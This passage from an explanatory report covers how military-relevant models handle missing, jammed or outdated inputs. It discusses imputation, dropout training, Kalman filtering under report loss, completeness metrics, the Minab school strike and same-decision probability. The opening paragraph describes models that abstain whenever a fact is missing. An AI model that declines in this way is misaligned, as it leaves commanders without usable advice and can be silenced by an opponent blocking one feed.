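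Abstaining too often would also be a problem. In these tests, the missing fact makes a question impossible to answer, whereas in a war some reports are always missing and the commander still has to act. A model that declined whenever it found a gap would rarely be useful, and an opponent could stop it from answering by blocking a single feed. A more helpful model would give its best plan, name the missing report that matters most and explain how that report could change the plan. The tests mainly score whether a model answered or abstained, so they give little indication of how well current models could do this.

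## Models trained to work with missing inputs

A language model can accept a battle report with sentences missing, because any text is a valid input. Models that classify radar tracks or forecast supplies usually take a fixed list of numbers, and most cannot run with a blank in the list. If a report does not arrive, software has to fill the blanks with substitute values.

The experiments comparing ways to fill in missing inputs used earthquake detectors, traffic sensors, fusion machines and simulated robots. None used military data, and in most of them the researchers removed inputs at random. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the methods work than of how well a military model would cope with jamming.

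### What the model receives in place of a report

Suppose a model decides which vehicles a fuel truck should visit first. At 10:00 a tank reported that its fuel was at 70% of capacity. Then its link failed, and it is now 11:30. The tank uses about 20% of its fuel capacity an hour when moving.

| Method | What the model receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | The tank looks empty and goes to the top of the list |
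| Average | 60%, the average for all the tanks | The tank looks no more urgent than most |
| Last value | 70% | The tank looks well supplied, even hours later |
| Mask | A placeholder and a flag for "no report" | The model can rely on other inputs, such as the fuel levels of nearby tanks |
| Mask and age | 70%, the flag and "90 minutes old" | The model can give the old reading less weight |
| Running belief | About 40%, probably between 25% and 70% | The tank moves up the list, and the range shows how uncertain its position is |

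Filling missing values with zeros is the easiest method and often the default, but it is safe only if the model can distinguish a filled-in zero from a real reading. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, tested forecasting models for tokamaks, machines that hold hot plasma in a magnetic field for nuclear fusion. One was an LSTM, a neural network that reads data in time order. Replacing a random half of all sensor values with zeros raised its forecast error by 57%. Repeating the last valid reading instead removed almost all of the extra error, because gaps lasted only about two readings at that rate of random deletion and the last value was still close to the truth. The last value may be wrong after a longer gap, as with a tank's fuel level reported 90 minutes ago.

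When software replaces a missing reading with the sensor's average, the average looks like an ordinary reading and can make predictions worse for sensors that are still working. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi et al., 2026) studied traffic detectors on Californian highways. One model forecast the traffic at each detector from the readings of all of them. On one network, its error was 42.9% lower than that of a model that used only each detector's own history. When half of the detectors stopped reporting and software filled in their averages, the shared model's error at the working detectors became 7.4% higher than the simpler model's. A supply model that combines reports from a whole division could have the same weakness, so that losing contact with one brigade would distort its advice about another whose reports all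 arrived.

A mask is a second list that marks which readings are real. Shabanpour and colleagues used a mask to replace the silent detectors' entries inside the model with estimates based on the working ones. With half of the same network silent, the model kept a 42.0% advantage over the simpler one. When they withheld the mask from the trained model, its error rose by 31% to 38% across three networks. The method depends on knowing which sensors have failed, so it would not help if a drone sighting that nobody was expecting were lost.

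Some designs give the model the age of the last value as well as a mask, because a mask alone does not distinguish a reading that is one minute old from one that is two hours old. The model can then learn how quickly each kind of reading becomes less useful. For example, a truck's position stays valid for a few minutes, while a bridge's does for years.

### Carrying a belief forward

A running belief is a set of probabilities for what the true situation might be. To follow a vehicle on a road network, the software repeats three steps:

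1. It moves the probabilities forward in time, using a model of how vehicles travel.
2. If a report arrives, it multiplies the probability of each location by the chance of getting that report if the vehicle were there, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.
3. If no report arrives, it leaves out the second step.

*R2PS* (2025) illustrates the process with a simulated pursuit. While the target is out of sight, the belief spreads over more and more locations. When the pursuers see the target again at the twelfth step, the belief shrinks to a single location.

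The software must not confuse a missing report with a report that nothing was there. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to sensors that return 1 for a target and 0 for no target. Suppose such a sensor overlooks 20% of real targets and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and the software puts the probability that a tank is in a certain wood at 50%. A 0 from the sensor lowers that probability to 17%. If the link fails and the software stores the missing reply as 0, the probability falls by the same amount, although the software has received no new evidence. Three missing replies stored this way lower it to below 1%.

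In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) tested belief models on simulated robot arms with tasks such as closing a drawer. With half of the observations deleted at random, the belief models kept 65–80% of their best performance, while simpler models, some of which also had a memory, kept 10–30%.

In *From Pixels to Cooperation*, Akin, Sethi and colleagues (2025) placed two simulated agents in a maze. One could see the walls but not the goal, and the other could only hear the goal. When the researchers replaced the sound with zeros in half of the steps, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, while a comparison model's rate fell from 82.1% to 30.9%. Akin and colleagues attribute the difference to the belief, but the comparison model differed only in how it combined the agents' inputs, so the experiment does not show how much the belief contributed. The paper's list of affiliations also contains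 apparent errors, such as placing Banaras Hindu University in the wrong city, so its figures need confirmation from another team.

The gaps in both experiments were short. If each observation has a 50% chance of arriving, a gap lasts two steps on average, and only about one gap in 500 lasts ten steps or more. Jamming may cover an area for an hour. After an hour without observations, the belief depends almost entirely on the model of how vehicles travel, and an enemy unit has good reason to move unpredictably.

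Errors can also spread from one estimate to another. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) examined simulated agents estimating each other's positions without exchanging messages. In a standard estimation method, the agents' movements depended on one another, so one estimate that drifted from the true position could make the others drift too.

Some systems replan at short intervals, which reduces their need for a long-lasting belief. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), groups of four robots kept revising their paths as they moved toward their goals, trying not to collide. Their success rate fell gradually as they lost more of each other's messages, even though they had trained without message loss. At 95% loss, only one robot in the published example finished its task. Replanning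 lets a robot that misses one message correct its path when the next arrives, but it does not let a commander correct a strike after the missile lands.

### How dropout training works

A mask or an average helps more if the model was trained with it. In dropout training, software replaces randomly chosen inputs in each training example with zeros or placeholders. The model makes its prediction from the remaining inputs, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Because the missing inputs vary from one example to the next, the model learns over thousands of examples to spread its reliance across inputs.

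Training can simulate different kinds of faults. In *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose the direction of a radio beam using a camera, a laser scanner and GPS. In one version, they removed a whole sensor from 15% of the training examples. In another, 50% of the examples were intact, 20% had one damaged input, 20% had one missing input, and 10% had both problems. The second mix is closer to conditions on a bad military network, where one feed may stop while another arrives with errors.

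### How much the training helps

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, measured the effect on a detector with eight input channels. Its task was to identify which of 28,462 short recordings contained an event, such as an earthquake or a machine fault. The recordings came from Japanese earthquake sensors, a fibre-optic cable in a Utah borehole and industrial machinery. The score, AUC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen recording with an event above one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

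The detector scored 1.000 with all eight channels, with or without dropout training. With four channels missing, it scored 0.741 without the training and 0.982 with it. With seven missing, the scores were 0.543 and 0.586, both close to chance.

Few of the detector's training examples had such a heavy loss. Kurosawa deleted each channel with a probability of 20% during training, so about one example in 22 would have exactly four channels missing, but only one in 12,000 would have seven missing. The scarcity of such examples cannot be the whole explanation, because two simpler networks with the same training still scored about 0.75 with a single channel left. The detector's more complex design, with eight parallel branches, gave it no advantage when channels were missing.

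The design did matter when the data were noisy. When the noise was nearly twice as strong as the signal, the elaborate detector scored 0.939, while the two simpler networks scored 0.572 and 0.532. An army that tests a model only with missing inputs could therefore choose one that fails when the inputs are noisy.

*From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) tested a small computer that diagnoses its own faults. It uses six sources of data, including sensor health, power and temperature, and network conditions. Five kinds of fault can occur alone or together, and a diagnosis counts as correct only if it names the exact combination. The full method uses dropout training, a mask and the age of each reading.

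| Sources missing | Full method | Same method without dropout training | Zero-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 90.9% | – |
| One | 89.6% | 85.8% | 82.7% |
| Two | 85.7% | 77.6% | 72.4% |
| Three | 78.9% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
| Four | 67.4% | – | – |

Dropout training added less than one point when all the data were present and 13.7 points when half of the sources were missing, so a test with complete data would have shown little of this benefit.

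The benefit depends on how much the inputs overlap. In *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026), a system that recognised people's activities from 19 sensors performed almost as well as with all of them until five were missing, after which results became worse and differed more between methods. *PULSE* (2026) describes a less favourable case, with four kinds of sensor recording people's movements, muscles and eyes. When motion capture was missing, dropout training raised the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from about 0.28 to 0.34. The same model scored 0.48 with motion capture, so the training recovered only part of the loss.

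Imputation, which fills in missing values with estimates, can work as well as dropout training. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) compared methods on medical data when only a quarter of the training cases were complete. Imputation and dropout training both reached a balanced accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for ordinary training and 0.46 for a neural network that adapted itself to the available inputs. Shabanpour and colleagues found a larger difference between kinds of estimate. With half of the detectors silent, reconstructing the missing readings from the working detectors cut the error by 20–39% compared with filling in averages.

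### When an opponent chooses what to remove

Random deletion measures a model's average performance over many possible losses, but an opponent would rather cause the most damaging one. Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis formalized this problem in *Nightmare at Test Time*, a 2006 paper on spam filters and handwritten digit recognition. They trained each classifier against an imagined opponent who could see every example and delete the inputs whose loss would hurt most, up to a fixed number K.

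Their classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each input therefore makes its own contribution to the right answer, and the worst case is easy to calculate:

worst-case score = full score − the K largest contributions to the right answer

Training then adjusts the weights until even the worst-case score is high enough on as many examples as possible.

In a simple example, two models each have five inputs and need a score above 5 to give the right answer. In the first, one input contributes 6 points and the other four contribute 1 point each. In the second, all five contribute 2 points each. Both score 10 with complete data, and both score 8 on average if one input is lost at random. If an opponent removes the most useful input, the first model drops to 4 and gives the wrong answer, while the second still scores 8.

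Spreading weight across inputs can reduce a model's accuracy if one input is much more informative than the others. A friendly aircraft's encrypted identification reply is better evidence than its speed or height, so a model that gave all three equal weight would make more mistakes when the reply arrived.

In a modern neural network, the inputs' contributions to the output are not separate, so developers usually have to try combinations of missing inputs to find the one that does the most harm. There are 70 combinations when four of eight inputs are missing, and 11,628 when five of nineteen are missing. Developers can shorten the search by grouping inputs that travel over the same link, because those inputs are likely to disappear together. Gupta found an example of this in 300 recordings from a British tokamak, where two instruments shared a trigger and always had the same proportion of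 their data missing.

An average score can hide a combination of missing channels on which a model fails. Kurosawa's 0.982 with four channels missing is an average over random choices of channels. It would still be 0.982 if 69 of the 70 possible combinations scored 0.989 and the last scored 0.5, which is no better than guessing. There is no sign that this happened, but a developer should report the lowest score as well as the average.

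In recent experiments that removed one input at a time, some losses did much more damage than others. In *PULSE*, losing motion capture lowered the trained model's score by 14.2 points, while losing the wearable motion sensors lowered it by 4.2. In Gupta's test, losing the measurement of the plasma's electric current raised the LSTM's forecast error by 140%, while losing either of two other groups of instruments raised it by less than 20%. The larger increase is unsurprising because the current was also the quantity the model had to forecast.

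The timing of a loss can matter more than its size. Gupta's models received the last 150 milliseconds of data and forecast the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead. Removing the earliest 60% of that data left the LSTM's error unchanged, but removing the most recent 20% raised it by 212%.

The same models also had to warn of disruptions, which are sudden collapses of the plasma that can damage the machine. With complete data, the LSTM gave an alarm before 26 of 50 disruptions. When Gupta replaced the last quarter of the data with zeros, it gave no alarms. Gupta injected these gaps to imitate equipment failure, but an opponent who started jamming just before an attack to hide it would cause a similar pattern of loss.

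Filling the gap with averages raised the alarm rate to 100%, and repeating the last value raised it to 96%. These increases don't show that the substitutions solved the problem, because the model cannot have had more information with a quarter of its data missing than with all of it. The averages also made its forecasts less accurate. The substitute values probably made the forecasts drop, which set off the alarm whether or not the data contained a warning. All 50 test recordings ended in a disruption, so Gupta could not calculate a false-alarm rate, and a system that always sounded the alarm would also have scored 100%. An air-defence battery with this fault would detect every missile but also fire on friendly aircraft.

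Worst-case results tend to overstate the damage from real jamming, because an opponent would seldom know which inputs a model relies on and could seldom block only those. The damage in a war would probably fall between the results for random and worst-case input loss, so both are worth measuring.

### Confident errors and lost information

Darvishi's system labels a diagnosis "unsupported" when too little evidence is left. With four sources missing, about 33% of diagnoses were wrong and 41% carried the label. With one source missing, 10.4% were wrong but only 4.1% carried it. At least 6.3% of all diagnoses were therefore wrong without that label, though some of these may have carried a milder one, "ambiguous". The "unsupported" label was least complete as a warning when little data was missing and average accuracy still looked good.

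The confidence figures also needed correction. When the system gave a diagnosis a 95% chance of being right, it was right about 91% of the time. Adjusting the figures against cases with known answers reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.9 percentage points to 0.3. Setting aside the least certain fifth of the cases then cut the error rate from 8.2% to 3.2%. These results come from faults that Darvishi introduced in a laboratory. Such a correction can work less well on cases unlike those used to make it, as Moon found with language models.

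Training cannot recover information that is missing from the data the model receives. Suppose 100 aircraft have identical radar tracks, 70 of them friendly and 30 hostile, and no identification reports arrive. The model cannot tell them apart. If it labels them all friendly, it is wrong about 30, and no other rule based on the same data would do better on average. Only another source of information, such as a second sensor or a voice call to headquarters, could reduce the number of errors.

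Dropout training deletes reports on friendly and hostile aircraft equally often, so a model learns to treat a missing report as no evidence of which side an aircraft is on. If 70 of every 100 aircraft are friendly, the model can learn to give an aircraft without a report a 70% chance of being friendly. Suppose an opponent then jams the area its own aircraft fly through, so that 90% of reports on hostile aircraft and 30% of reports on friendly aircraft fail to arrive. Of every 100 aircraft, 27 hostile and 21 friendly ones now have no report. The model still gives each of these 48 a 70% chance of being friendly, but the true figure is 44%.

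Developers could instead delete reports during training in the pattern they expect an attack to cause, but they would have to guess before the war whether jamming would mainly hide hostile aircraft or cut off reports from friendly ones.

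## Measuring what did not arrive and how old the rest is

A mask helps a model only if its software can identify which reports are missing, and a model can discount an old reading only if it has the reading's age. A commander deciding whether to act on a recommendation needs the same facts. These facts can be hard to get because a unit that loses its link also loses the easiest way to find out what it is not receiving.

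In the early 2000s, the Pentagon was starting to connect its sensors and weapons by network. It wanted to measure what better information was worth, and turned to RAND, an American research organisation. *Exploring Information Superiority* (Perry, Signori and Boon, 2004) proposed formulas for the quality of a shared picture of the battlefield. The picture's *completeness* is how free it is of gaps, its *correctness* is how closely it agrees with reality, and its *currency* is the time the system takes to produce and distribute it. The formulas score each from 0 to 1 for the sensors, for the fusion of their reports and for the network that carries the result to users.

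Their formulas are more useful to an engineer comparing designs than to a commander in the middle of a battle. For example, they calculate the network's completeness, the probability that every user receives the picture, by multiplying the users' separate probabilities. If 20 users each have a 95% chance, the score is 0.36. That is a useful warning about the design, but users cannot tell from it what is missing from their own screens.

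The currency score is also hard to interpret. It equals e^(−t), where t is the delay, so a one-hour delay scores 0.37 if t is in hours and almost zero if t is in minutes. Reporting the data's age in minutes is clearer.

For sensors, completeness depends on the share of enemy units they have detected. Testers know the total number of enemy units in an exercise because they control both sides, but nobody knows it in a war. Perry and colleagues called their framework incomplete and wanted it tested with experiments and historical battles.

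### Completeness, plain and weighted

To measure the effect of a bad link, it is easier to compare the received data with the accessible data, because friendly systems hold the accessible data and somebody can count it:

completeness = total weight of received items ÷ total weight of accessible items

If ten equally weighted reports are accessible and eight arrive, completeness is 0.8. If the two missing reports instead carry 40% of the total weight together, completeness is 0.6. Perry and colleagues apply their importance weights to correctness, but weighting completeness is at least as important, because an opponent will try to block the reports that matter most.

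Both figures are worth calculating. If losses don't depend on content, the two should be about equal over a large number of reports. If the weighted figure is well below the plain one, the link has mainly lost important reports, and the staff has reason to suspect that someone is choosing what to block.

Riley, Whalen and Zlatkin (2022), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Dynamic Military Information Prioritization*, describe a method that their company, Design Interactive, developed for deciding what to send first over a poor link. The commander sets the weights by listing the information the mission requires and giving each requirement a priority. Software then breaks the requirements and the incoming reports into topics. To score a report, it multiplies the number of topics the report shares with each requirement by that requirement's priority and adds up the results.

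In their example, the commander wants to know about combat within a town (priority 5), friendly helicopters entering the town (priority 2) and friendly casualties (priority 5). A report of sniper fire at US troops in the town has the topics "combat", "casualty" and "within town". It shares two topics with the first requirement and one with each of the others, so its weight is 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 17.

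The method is easy to check by hand, so its flaws are easy to find. For example, a report of a friendly helicopter entering the town would score 9, and 5 of those points would come from the requirement about combat, only because both mention the town. The method also requires the software to identify topics correctly. On a set of invented messages, the software's accuracy was 94%, but about one in five of the topics it assigned was wrong.

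A bigger problem is that the priorities reflect what the commander expected. A report of something nobody anticipated may match none of the requirements and get a weight of zero, though it could be the most important report of the day.

The result also depends on what counts as an item. A truck that sends its position every minute produces 60 reports an hour, but only the newest matters for finding it now. If the link loses the first 59 and delivers the last, a count of messages gives a completeness of 0.02 even though the position is up to date. It makes more sense to count the trucks that have a recent enough report. Every report matters, however, for events that add up, such as withdrawals from a store of shells. Adding up separate weights also fails to account for repetition, since losing one of two reports of the same fact is much less harmful than losing both.

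### How a cut-off receiver can know what was sent

A receiver can calculate completeness only if it knows how many reports the senders produced. Sequence numbers are the simplest way to find out. If a drone numbers its reports and headquarters receives 41, 42 and 45, headquarters knows that it is missing 43 and 44. But it can detect a gap only when a later report arrives. If 45 is the last report to arrive, headquarters can't tell from the numbers alone whether the drone has sent nothing since or the link has lost 46 to 60.

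A regular "still here" signal, which engineers call a heartbeat, can settle this. Once a minute, the drone sends a few bytes with its name, the time and the number of its latest report. If the last report received was number 45, a heartbeat with the number 48 shows that the drone has made three more, while one with the number 45 shows that it is working but has made no new report. Tracking software can then avoid mistaking a lost report for a search that found nothing.

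Heartbeats give the number of missing reports but not their subjects. To identify the missing reports, the sender can transmit a short list of its recent reports, with the time, topic and weight of each. An entry might take 50 bytes, compared with five million for the image it describes, so the list can get through on a radio link far too slow for the images. The list includes weights because a receiver cannot weigh a report it has not read. If an entry shows that an identification report on an approaching aircraft is waiting to be sent, an operator can ask for it by voice.

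When reports follow a schedule, a staff can count the missing ones even if nothing gets through. Ten minutes of silence from a platoon leader who reports every minute means ten missing reports. Chance sightings follow no schedule, so the staff has to use their usual rate to estimate how many are missing. Suppose a drone normally reports 12 sightings an hour and has been silent for half an hour. The best guess is six missing sightings, and if sightings occur independently at a steady rate, the true number will be between 2 and 11 about 96% of the time. The estimate matters most during an attack, when jamming is most likely, but it will tend to be too low then because sightings become more frequent.

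Heartbeats and lists are radio transmissions, which an enemy can detect, so a unit keeping radio silence will not send them. Headquarters needs to know about planned silences in advance. Otherwise it may treat a unit following orders as one the enemy has cut off.

If the heartbeats and lists stop as well, the receiver can give only a dated figure. Suppose the last list arrived at 10:00, when ten equally important reports existed and eight had come in, and nothing more has arrived by 10:30. Completeness was 80% at 10:00 and cannot have risen since. It is now 50% if the senders have produced six more reports, and 20% if they have produced 30 more. At 10:30 it would be accurate for software to display "80% at 10:00, unknown since", but misleading to display only "80%".

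The receiver's data also does not show whether a silent sensor is jammed, broken, destroyed or switched off, and its records omit any sensor that joined the network after the link broke. The staff can calculate the true figure only after the link returns and the records at both ends are reconciled.

### Age of information

Age of information is the time since the newest received report was generated. If a drone sees a vehicle at 10:00 and its report arrives at 10:03, the information is already three minutes old, and it keeps aging until a newer report arrives. A report from 09:50 that arrives at 10:05 after waiting in a queue doesn't make the information fresher, because the 10:00 report is newer. Software can calculate this age correctly only if every report includes the time of the observation and the clocks agree.

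When a source reports at regular intervals and each report has the same independent chance p of arriving, the average age is:

average age = delivery delay + interval × (1/p − 1/2)

When reports are sent every 10 minutes with a 3-minute delay, the average age is 8 minutes if every report arrives, 18 minutes if half arrive, and 48 minutes if a fifth arrive.

The possible error in a moving target's position grows with the age of the last report. Suppose a ship can make 20 knots, or 20 nautical miles an hour, and nobody has seen it for 90 minutes. It could have gone up to 30 nautical miles in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle of π × 30², or about 2,830 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes the circle would have covered only about 314. The area grows with the square of the age, so three times the age means nine times the area to search. A large circle may also contain merchant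 ships, and then finding a ship near the expected position is no longer good evidence that it is the right one.

The circle is a worst case. Given coastlines, shipping lanes and its last known course, the ship is usually much more likely to be in some parts of the circle than others, although an enemy captain who expects a search has a reason to head for an unlikely part.

Conversely, dividing the error a decision can tolerate by the object's speed gives the maximum age of a usable report. The speeds and tolerances here are illustrative.

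| Object | Speed | Tolerable error | Oldest usable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 450 knots | 5 nautical miles | 40 seconds |
| Truck | 40 km/h | 1 km | 90 seconds |
| Soldier on foot | 5 km/h | 500 m | 6 minutes |
| Ship | 20 knots | 5 nautical miles | 15 minutes |

A single age limit for every report would therefore be too strict for ships or much too loose for aircraft.

### When lost reports make an estimate useless

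The ship's possible distance from its last known position grows by the same amount every hour. Other errors grow in proportion to their size. Suppose the number of disease cases in a camp grows by 20% a day. If the medical staff's estimate is 100 cases too low today and no new count arrives, it will be 120 too low tomorrow and 144 too low the day after.

For quantities like this, a small increase in lost reports can make a usable estimate useless, as Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues showed in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004). They studied the Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that forecasts the state at each step and corrects the forecast if a report arrives. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the true state by a number *a* and adds a random disturbance.

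Let P be the average squared error of the forecast, q the average squared size of the disturbance, and λ (lambda) the probability that a report arrives.

1. If the report is lost, the squared error of the next forecast is a²P + q. When a is greater than 1, the old error has grown.
2. If the report arrives, the correction brings the error below a fixed limit that depends on the accuracy of the reports, however large the error was before.
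3. Only lost reports can therefore make the error snowball. They occur with probability 1 − λ, so each step multiplies the average squared error by (1 − λ)a² and adds an amount that never exceeds a fixed limit.
4. The average stays bounded only if that multiplier is below 1, which means that λ must be greater than 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.2, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 0.31. If the daily case counts in the camp get through less than 31% of the time, the average squared error grows without limit. Even above the threshold, the error rises steeply as the arrival rate falls towards it. With q = 1, the lowest possible long-run average, q ÷ (1 − (1 − λ)a²), is about 7 when 40% of reports arrive and about 48 when 32% do.

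For a ship on a steady course, the threshold is zero, because its position does not multiply from one step to the next (a = 1, so 1 − 1/1 = 0). If the filter has the ship's speed slightly wrong, the squared error grows with the square of the number of missed reports. The probability of a long gap shrinks faster than the squared error grows, because each extra missed report multiplies that probability by 1 − λ. Any constant chance of getting a report, however small, therefore keeps the average squared error bounded.

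A bounded error can still be too large to be useful. Suppose the ship is due to report every ten minutes and the speed estimate is wrong by two knots. The typical position error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 4 nautical miles if 10% of the reports arrive and about 47 nautical miles if 1% arrive.

The threshold of 0.31 also assumes that the network loses each report independently. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledged that this was a simplification, and jamming usually comes in spells. A later paper with the same main title, *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012), analysed a link that switches between good and bad periods.

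An army should record how long outages last as well as the percentage of reports that arrive, because long outages can make the average squared error grow without limit even when most reports arrive. Suppose, in a calculation like the one above, that good periods last 90 steps on average and outages last ten, so that 90% of reports arrive. An outage then has a 90% chance of continuing at each step. With a = 1.2, the multiplier during an outage is 0.9 × 1.44, or about 1.3, so the average squared error grows without limit, although the arrival rate is almost three times the threshold. For the average to stay bounded, outages would have to last less than about 3.3 steps on average.

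Even when the average squared error is unlimited, the error is moderate most of the time because long gaps are rare. If each report independently has a 25% chance of arriving, which is below the threshold for a = 1.2, the chance that the last ten were all lost is only 5.6%. The rare long gaps produce enormous errors that dominate the average. Dey and Schenato proved in *Heavy-tails in Kalman filtering with packet losses* that under certain conditions the error settles into a distribution of this kind. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, instead calculated the probability that the filter's expected squared error stays within a chosen limit. Commanders would probably find "a 90% chance that the ship is within five miles of this point" easier to use than an average squared error, because it bears directly on a decision.

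Sinopoli and colleagues also pointed out that the chance of losing a report can depend on what the target is doing, such as moving near the edge of the sensors' coverage. The data is then missing not at random, and the threshold may not hold.

### A strike based on old data

A building's use can change even though its position does not. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the civilian death toll at 156, including 120 children. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base but had stopped being part of the base more than a decade earlier, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show separate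 entrances had been added by early 2016, and that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation, so the public explanation comes mainly from anonymous officials. Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said the coordinates came from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets did not know.

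The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains how that could happen. The analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a software tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its record. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

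None of these accounts mentions a jammed or broken link. The analyst's note was in a friendly system, but no link connected that system to the target database. A completeness figure that counts only the data existing links should deliver could have been 100% even without the note. So before a war, somebody also needs to list the friendly databases that hold relevant data but have no link to the model.

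It is less clear whether AI played a part. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed human analysts. They said the compound probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. O'Connor, writing eight months later, cites several media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Decoder reports that an AI system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not report that the school was among them. The evidence for outdated data is much stronger than the evidence for an AI error.

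RAND's measure of currency would not have revealed the problem, because it covers only the time a system takes to produce and distribute its picture. A seven-year-old record that reaches a commander in two seconds would score almost perfectly. Age of information would have revealed the problem if the software had counted from the last time somebody established what the building was used for, but not if it had counted from the latest staff review, which would have made the record look recent.

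### Whether the missing item matters

Perry and colleagues distinguish the quality of information, which does not depend on the situation, from its value, which depends on the decision. Completeness and age measure quality. An air-defence unit may have 19 of the 20 accessible reports on an approaching aircraft, a plain completeness of 0.95, but lack the identification report that would have stopped it from firing.

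A decision can also be right when completeness is low. Suppose a supply officer has fuel reports from three of ten tanks, a completeness of 0.3, and one of those tanks has just reported that it is empty. If the rule is to send the fuel truck to the tank with the least fuel, the officer can send it there, because none of the seven missing reports could show less than zero.

Weights help only partly, because they reflect a subject's general importance. Judging a single recommendation requires its same-decision probability, the chance that it would stay the same if the missing data arrived. Whether a report is too old also depends on the decision. A 90-minute-old position is a poor basis for sending a helicopter to meet a 20-knot ship, but it is enough to show that the ship cannot have reached a port 200 nautical miles from that position.

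## The chance that the missing data would change the recommendation

An air-defence unit is tracking an unknown aircraft. From the received data, its model estimates a 0.80 probability that the aircraft is hostile, and it recommends firing at 0.70 or above. Another friendly unit has sent the aircraft an electronic identification query, but a failed link has delayed its report of the result. The commander knows that the report is missing, but not whether it could change the recommendation.

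Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a measure for this in 2010. The same-decision probability is the probability that the recommendation would stay the same if the missing data arrived. The definition in Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, amounts to three steps:

1. List everything the missing data could turn out to be.
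2. For each possibility, calculate how probable it is given the received data, and what the model would then recommend.
3. Add up the probabilities of the possibilities that leave the recommendation unchanged.

### The aircraft example

Suppose 90% of friendly aircraft reply to the query, and 5% of hostile aircraft send a reply that passes for a friendly one. Of 100 aircraft with this track, 80 are hostile and 20 are friendly.

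| Result of the query | Hostile aircraft | Friendly aircraft | Chance of this result | Probability of hostile | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 4 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Hold fire |
| No reply | 76 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.97 | Fire |

The same-decision probability is 0.78, so there is a 22% chance that the missing report would reverse the advice.

Now suppose the missing report is about whether the aircraft's radar is on, as it is for 60% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones. The probability that the aircraft is hostile rises to 0.86 if the radar is on and falls to 0.73 if it is off. Both are above the 0.70 threshold, so the report cannot change the recommendation and the same-decision probability is 1. Completeness is the same in both examples because each is missing one report.

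The advice can be wrong even when the same-decision probability is 1. The aircraft still has a 20% chance of being friendly, and the radar report would reduce that chance only slightly.

The missing data can also concern the sensors themselves. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two sensors both give a positive reading, which puts the probability of the event they are meant to detect at 0.88, above the 0.60 threshold for acting. Nobody knows whether each sensor is working, stuck on positive or giving the opposite of the truth. Only four of the nine combinations would leave the decision unchanged, but they are by far the most likely, so the same-decision probability is 0.975.

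### Why the model's confidence is not enough

The model's 0.80 is the average of 0.18 and 0.97, weighted by the chance of each possible reply. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) calls an average like this the expected prediction. It is a sensible basis for acting without the report, but it does not show how often the report would change the advice.

A more confident model can give less stable advice. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of an intruder-detection system with four sensors, two of which had reported. Both versions used a decision threshold of 0.5. The first put the probability of an intruder at 0.775 and the second at 0.599. The same-decision probability was 78% for the first version and 100% for the second, because the second version's missing sensors were too weak to reverse its decision.

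The result also depends on the threshold, and *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) examines how robust the measure is to changes in the threshold. In the aircraft example, the same-decision probability for the missing reply is 0.78 at any threshold between 0.19 and 0.80, so the commander does not need to set the threshold precisely. For the radar report, however, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 lowers the same-decision probability from 1 to 0.56, because an aircraft with its radar off then falls below the threshold. Software could reveal this by showing the same-decision probability at several thresholds.

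Two missing reports can together change a recommendation that neither could change alone. Suppose the unit lacks the radar report and a second, independent report on another feature, which is also present in 60% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones. Neither report could reverse the advice alone, but if both features are absent, the probability that the aircraft is hostile falls to 0.64, which is low enough to reverse it. There is a 20% chance that both are absent, so the same-decision probability for the pair is 0.80. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which neither of two unobserved facts changes the most probable answer but the combination does. Software that checks missing items one at a time would wrongly report that nothing important was missing.

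### Value of information and the cost of waiting

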